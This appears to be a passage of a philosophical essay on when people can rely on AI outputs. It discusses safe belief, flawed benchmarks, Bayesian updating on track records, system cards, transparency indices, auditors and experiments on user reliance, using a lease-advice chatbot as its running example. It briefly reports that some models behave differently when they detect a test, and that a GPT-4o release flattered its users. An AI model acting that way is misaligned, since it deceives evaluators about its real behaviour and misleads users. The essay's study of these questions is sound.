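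Limiting a claim of reliability to certain conditions is sensible if someone can state those conditions in advance. Otherwise, people could defend any system as reliable by excluding each kind of failure after it happened. A record of performance can't reveal those limits until something has gone wrong, whereas the engineers on Ariane 5 could have found them beforehand by examining the design.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

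Vandenburgh argues that even a high success rate in actual use isn't enough for trust. Building on work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), he imagines a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images come from different collections, which differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders. The network learns to use that space to tell positive images from negative ones, and it might still be right about most patients.

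Vandenburgh compares this with a well-known legal puzzle. One company runs 80 per cent of the buses in a city, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Anyone who always blamed that company would be right about four times in five, but a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. He argues that we should trust a system only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are true. On his preferred account, knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false. The hospital's diagnosis fails this condition even when it is correct, because the network might well have given the same result for a healthy patient standing in the same position.

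Safety is less demanding than it sounds. Vandenburgh describes a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The program uses the irrelevant number but can never be wrong because of it, so its answers are safe. A network also doesn't have to withstand every possible trick or change, only those likely where people use it. If it mistakes SARS for Covid-19, its diagnoses could be safe in a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS but not in one that sees it often.

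A reliabilist can reply that using the wrong feature matters only if it makes the network less accurate in practice. This is mostly right about how confident someone should be. A doctor who has good evidence that the network is right about 95 per cent of patients like hers can reasonably be 95 per cent confident in its diagnosis, even if she doesn't know it is correct. Vandenburgh would say she shouldn't stop investigating yet, which is sensible when another test is cheap and a mistake would be serious. But even a doctor who cares only about accuracy should want to know about the shoulders, because the network's record may no longer apply if the hospital starts positioning patients differently.

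### Reasons of the user's own

The objections so far concern the system, but Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability also depends on who is using it. They discuss a robot designed to help emergency services explore places that may be radioactive. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could conclude that the object is certainly a door, whereas somebody who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. The robot also draws a radiation map, which its developers designed for solid sources. A police officer who didn't know this could misread the map in a laboratory with contaminated air.

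They add that the required success rate depends on what is at stake. In a standard philosophical example, a driver remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays and decides to wait until then to pay in a cheque. Her memory seems good enough if a delay would cost her a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether high stakes change what she knows or only what she should do. Either way, the officer needs better evidence than someone using the same robot in a demonstration.

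Schmidt and Blatt also hold that responsible users need their own reasons to think a system is reliable. A strict reliabilist would deny this, and may be right about the child who copies sums from a calculator. But the officer has to decide whether to enter the room, and she can base that decision only on what she knows or has heard from people she has reason to trust.

### When the record is faulty

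A benchmark score can also be misleading for the cases the benchmark contains. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects. A model changes a program's code to solve each problem, and automatic tests check whether the change works. AI companies have often quoted their models' scores on the benchmark, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, covers the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and rates the benchmark as flawed.

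OpenAI examined 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved all 500 problems correctly could score as low as 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could make their scores too high. Running the benchmark again would not correct either fault. People had to read the tests to find the first, and they needed evidence about the models' training data to find the second. A buyer who wants to know how well a model will handle new code needs this information about training data to interpret even a perfect score.

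Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so their record in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

### How quickly a record outweighs first impressions

Suppose that a housing charity is considering a chatbot for questions about leases, and that its record is sound. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the chatbot gets either 1 per cent or 20 per cent of such questions wrong. An adviser asks it 20 questions about standard leases, checks the answers and finds them all correct. The chance of this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, if the error rate is 1 per cent, and 0.80²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, if it is 20 per cent. The result therefore favours the lower rate by

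(0.99/0.80)²⁰ ≈ 71 to 1

By Bayes' rule, the adviser should multiply her earlier odds by 71. If what she had read about the chatbot's design left her only 10 per cent confident in the lower rate, her odds were 1 to 9. They are now 71 to 9, which is a confidence of about 89 per cent. Colleagues who began with different opinions would end up close to her:

| Confidence in the 1% rate before the test | Confidence after 20 correct answers | Chance that the next similar answer is wrong |
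|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.0% |

Before the test, they would have put the chance of a wrong answer at between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent. Twenty correct answers to relevant questions have removed most of that disagreement, though a single wrong answer would have favoured the higher of the two error rates by 20 to 1. The result also depends on assuming that only those two rates are possible, because by the 3/n rule 20 correct answers alone leave open a rate of about 15 per cent. Without that assumption, a longer record of correct answers to relevant questions would still leave people's first impressions of the design with little influence.

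Now suppose that the error rate on standard leases really is 1 per cent, but that 30 per cent of tenants' questions concern leases that landlords have rewritten. The adviser tested none of these, and the chatbot gets 20 per cent of them wrong. The expected error rate over all the questions is

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%

This is nearly seven times what her test suggested, and about nine in ten of the errors come from the rewritten leases. Testing the chatbot on more of the standard leases would hardly help, because even if it never made a mistake on those, the overall error rate would still be 6 per cent.

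The adviser could discover the problem by testing some rewritten leases, but she would first need a reason to suspect that they were different. Design information can give her one. The training text may have included few rewritten leases, or researchers may have found that the network tends to repeat what leases usually say. Design information is therefore most useful for judging whether the tested cases resemble the current one. A tenant can see that her landlord has rewritten the pet clause, but to judge whether that raises the chance of a wrong answer from one in a hundred to one in five, she needs to know something about the chatbot's training or mechanism, or find someone who has tested it on leases like hers.

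## How design information reaches the person relying on an output

The company that made the tenant's chatbot has much of the information she would need, including what text it trained the model on, which answers its raters preferred and which tests the model failed. But it publishes only some of this information. Outsiders can check only part of what it publishes, and the tenant may not know how to interpret it.

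### What a system card tells the tenant

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish each model with a model card, a short document giving the model's intended uses and its accuracy under different conditions and for different groups of people. AI companies now publish longer documents called system cards, which also describe a model's safeguards and report tests for dangerous behaviour.

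Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long, but only a short passage describes the training data. The passage lists public web text up to March 2025, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text that Anthropic generated. Most of the card reports tests for risks, such as whether the models would help someone make a weapon or would deceive their users.

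A tenant using one of these two models could infer that it had learned nothing in training about changes to the law on pets after March 2025. She could also infer that AI models had written some of the training text, which matters if traits can pass from one model to another in the way Cloud and colleagues found. But the passage doesn't say how much of the text was about leases, and the card gives no error rate for questions about them. The card is more useful for deciding whether the models are too dangerous to release than for deciding whether to believe an answer about keeping a dog.

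### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their main foundation models, the large models that other products run on. The index has 100 yes-or-no items, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

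Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, such as its data and computing power, averaging 9.2 of the 34 points available. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (scored on its Claude 4 models) each received at most three points, and Mistral and Midjourney received none. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, adds that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing for basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

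Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from describing their data and computing. Yet IBM received all 34 points for disclosing this information, and 95 overall, which shows that a company can do so. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for more information than the public does. Its score doesn't show that its model is more accurate. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a company can reveal a lot about a system that performs poorly, and little about one that performs well.

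None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure performance, so readers can't tell whether other scores have the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often left out details outsiders would need to repeat a test.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this probably exaggerates the decline. Fifty-five of the 100 items were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. The actions of individual companies are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

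Outsiders can make up for some of the missing design information by testing models themselves. But Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's annual survey of AI, reports that companies rarely release their training code. Most often they let outsiders use a model only through a connection to the company's own computers. A business choosing a chatbot therefore has to judge it largely by its performance and what its maker has written about it.

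Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on sale. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main collections of data, the websites that supplied the most text, and whether AI models generated any of it. Companies must give more technical information to businesses that build products on the model, and further documentation to regulators who ask for it.

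If a letting agency had bought the tenant's chatbot from a software firm, the firm would be entitled to more information about the underlying model than the tenant would. She could check whether the public summary listed a website she knew to be good on tenancy law. If it did, she would have some reason to think the model had been trained on accurate material, though not that it had learned it. The summary also falls short of the design publicity Loi and colleagues proposed, because it need not explain how the model's developer turned the goal of accurate answers into something it could train for.

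Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed it scored slightly higher than the others, mostly on information about how people may use their models. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that the code made them more open.

### Relying on someone who has checked

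Drivers rely on other people who have read the engineering documents for their brakes. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that an opaque AI system leaves nobody to rely on in this way.

Koskinen's argument begins with scientists, who constantly use results that they lack the expertise to check. Many philosophers think this is reasonable only because the colleagues who produced the results are responsible people who answer for their work. These philosophers use "trust" in the narrower sense that applies only to people. Their account also covers scientific instruments, since a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. But if a network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, Koskinen argues, no engineer knows everything that matters about how it reached a result. Nobody can then take full responsibility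 for the result, and the scientist relies on it blindly.

Koskinen gives the example of a small printed sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When the sticker is in view, image classifiers tend to label the image a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why the sticker works. An engineer could have vouched for such a classifier in good faith the day before Brown and colleagues announced the sticker.

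Koskinen accepts that the tests Durán and Formanek recommend describe how scientists use opaque systems. She objects that a system can pass them without any responsible person understanding it. She also considers treating a scientist and her software as a single extended agent, for which the scientist is responsible. Some philosophers allow this only if the scientist can monitor the software's workings, which an opaque network prevents. Others drop that condition, but then the scientist would be responsible for something she does not understand.

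In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that people often take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents can't explain everything a three-year-old does, and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI, but parents are commonly liable for damage the child causes. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so Koskinen's standard would prevent them from taking responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters proposes a weaker standard: developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Independent auditors could check this. He also warns that the stronger standard would give companies an excuse when their products fail.

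Peters is right about the excuse, but his example of the child is less helpful to someone deciding what to believe. If the child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents must pay for it, but their liability gave the neighbour no reason to expect that the child wouldn't break it. Similarly, the tenant might be able to claim compensation for a wrong answer without ever having had good reason to believe it. Peters's weaker standard helps the tenant only if the developers can keep the chatbot reliable. OpenAI designed, monitored and controlled GPT-4o and still released a version that flattered its users.

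Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque network, even if nobody understands how it works, if tests have convincingly established its reliability for the purpose at hand and they can trust the researchers who ran the tests. His example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered a contest whose organisers compare predictions with laboratory measurements that the competitors haven't seen. Many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements. To rely on that result, a biologist needs the organisers to have kept the measurements secret and scored the entries fairly.

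*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also defends AlphaFold. It starts from three claims that can't all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. It keeps the first two and rejects the third.

AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case because biologists had already measured the shapes of many thousands of proteins and could test its predictions against them. No comparable collection of correct answers exists for questions about leases, and the correct answer can change with the law.

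### An auditor's report

Suppose an auditor tests the tenant's chatbot on several hundred leases and certifies it as accurate. By Koskinen's standard, the tenant still has nobody to trust, because the auditor doesn't know how the network works. Ortmann's standard fits the tenant's problem better, because a well-chosen sample can show how likely the answer is to be true.

But the evidence reaches her through people, and Koskinen is right that their honesty and care matter. Suppose that a careful auditor would certify 95 per cent of accurate chatbots and 5 per cent of inaccurate ones, whereas a careless auditor certifies them all. If the tenant was 50 per cent confident in her chatbot and knows that the auditor was careful, the certificate should raise her confidence to 95 per cent. Now suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the auditor was careless. The chances of a certificate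 are then

accurate chatbot: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 96%

inaccurate chatbot: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 24%

Her confidence should rise only to 0.96/(0.96 + 0.24), or 80 per cent. It would help her to know who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor has ever refused a certificate.

Like the housing charity's adviser, an auditor needs some design information to decide which leases to test. Partial knowledge is enough for this, so an auditor can do the job well without meeting Koskinen's standard.

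Outside checks on the largest developers exist, but they are uneven and mostly concern other questions. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release. The safety chapter of the EU code commits its signatories to outside evaluation in many cases, but this evaluation concerns severe risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published grades for AI companies' safety practices. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company received more than a C+, and that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments. The grades rate companies, so the tenant could not have used them to find out how often a chatbot misreads a lease.

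### Whether the information improves judgement

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people judge a model's outputs better when they can see how it works. In a series of experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the price, which was the same in both cases.

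When a model used only a few facts about each flat, people who could see its workings were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as those it made on flats with an odd combination of rooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

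For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model whose answers were sometimes wrong. People relied more on an answer when the model explained it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

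Suppose that 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and that users accept 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers. They accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so 20 per cent of what they accept is false. If explanations lead them to accept 85 per cent of both, they accept 68 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and 20 per cent is still false. They trust the chatbot more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If sources instead lead them to accept 85 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, 8 of the 76 answers they accept are false, or about 11 per cent.

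A source helps partly because a user can check the answer against it instead of trusting the chatbot. A statement of uncertainty can help even if the user checks nothing. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Phrases without "I", such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

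If a chatbot hedged every answer equally, its users couldn't tell from the hedging which answers to check. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people who read language models' ordinary explanations thought the models more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the probability that each model had internally assigned to its answer. This in effect gave users a little information from inside the network, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

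These experiments all attached information to particular predictions or answers, so they don't show whether the tenant would judge her chatbot's answers more accurately after reading a system card or taking a lesson on how language models work. The 2021 results are a reason not to assume she would.

### What users can reasonably do

Chatbots are so easy to use that people may not think to ask how far to trust them. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a chatbot can feel effortless to talk to even when its data and workings are hidden. It calls itself "I", and its words may appear one after another as though somebody were typing them. The researchers argue that this encourages some users to treat it as a person and trust it too much. In March 2023, one of the researchers asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted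 the Mona Lisa. Google gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. Chatbots have become more accurate since.

The paper *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") argues that people can reasonably stop questioning an AI system as long as they stay vigilant, meaning ready to suspend trust when signs of a malfunction appear. This vigilance does not include constantly looking for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust.

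A user may not be able to tell from the wording of an answer about her lease that it is wrong. From design information, she can learn which features of her question make a wrong answer more likely, such as a recent change in the law or a clause that few leases contain. She could learn a handful of these without reading a system card.

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, make a similar case with an imaginary device called EarSpeak, which tells blind people what is in front of them. Saira, an imagined user, has used it for so long that she no longer notices its voice. The philosopher Michael Wheeler had proposed making AI tools harder to use in this absorbed way, so that people would notice the tools' errors. Naeem and Hauser think Saira can use EarSpeak responsibly if she is in a position to notice when it stops working properly. For example, if it stays silent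 in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, she can realise that something is wrong.

If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can keep a dog, she may not find out until the landlord objects months later, and if it wrongly says she can't, she may never find out. Users who rarely learn of a chatbot's errors can't become good at spotting them through experience, so they need warnings from the chatbot or from someone who has tested it.

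How much a user should investigate also depends on what she can do. In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013), a paper about search engines with secret filtering, Boaz Miller and Isaac Record argued that people have a responsibility to find out, as far as they can, whether the information they rely on is biased or incomplete. This responsibility depends partly on the tools available to them. A person who can't learn how the filter works can still consult other sources, and her belief is better justified if she does.

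The tenant can't inspect her chatbot's weights, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for not doing so. But she has the lease, so she can ask the chatbot which clause it relied on and read that clause in a minute. If she stands to lose her home, she can also consult a housing adviser. Few people could do as much for every answer they get from a chatbot, and a company that withholds its chatbot's error rates makes it harder to know which answers are worth checking this carefully.

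She might also ask a second chatbot. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) compares choosing between AI systems with choosing between human experts. Bell suggests approaching such choices by treating the systems as if they were human witnesses, without supposing that they have intentions. The comparison is useful here because a second witness adds little evidence if both heard the same rumour.

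Suppose each chatbot answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about leases correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so an answer on which they agree has about a 99 per cent chance of being right. If they learned some of the same mistakes from the same websites, both might be wrong 5 per cent of the time and both right 85 per cent. An agreed answer would then have about a 94 per cent chance of being right, only a little better than one chatbot's answer alone. To judge which figure is closer to the truth, the tenant would need to know how much training data the two chatbots share, and companies seldom disclose enough for her to tell.
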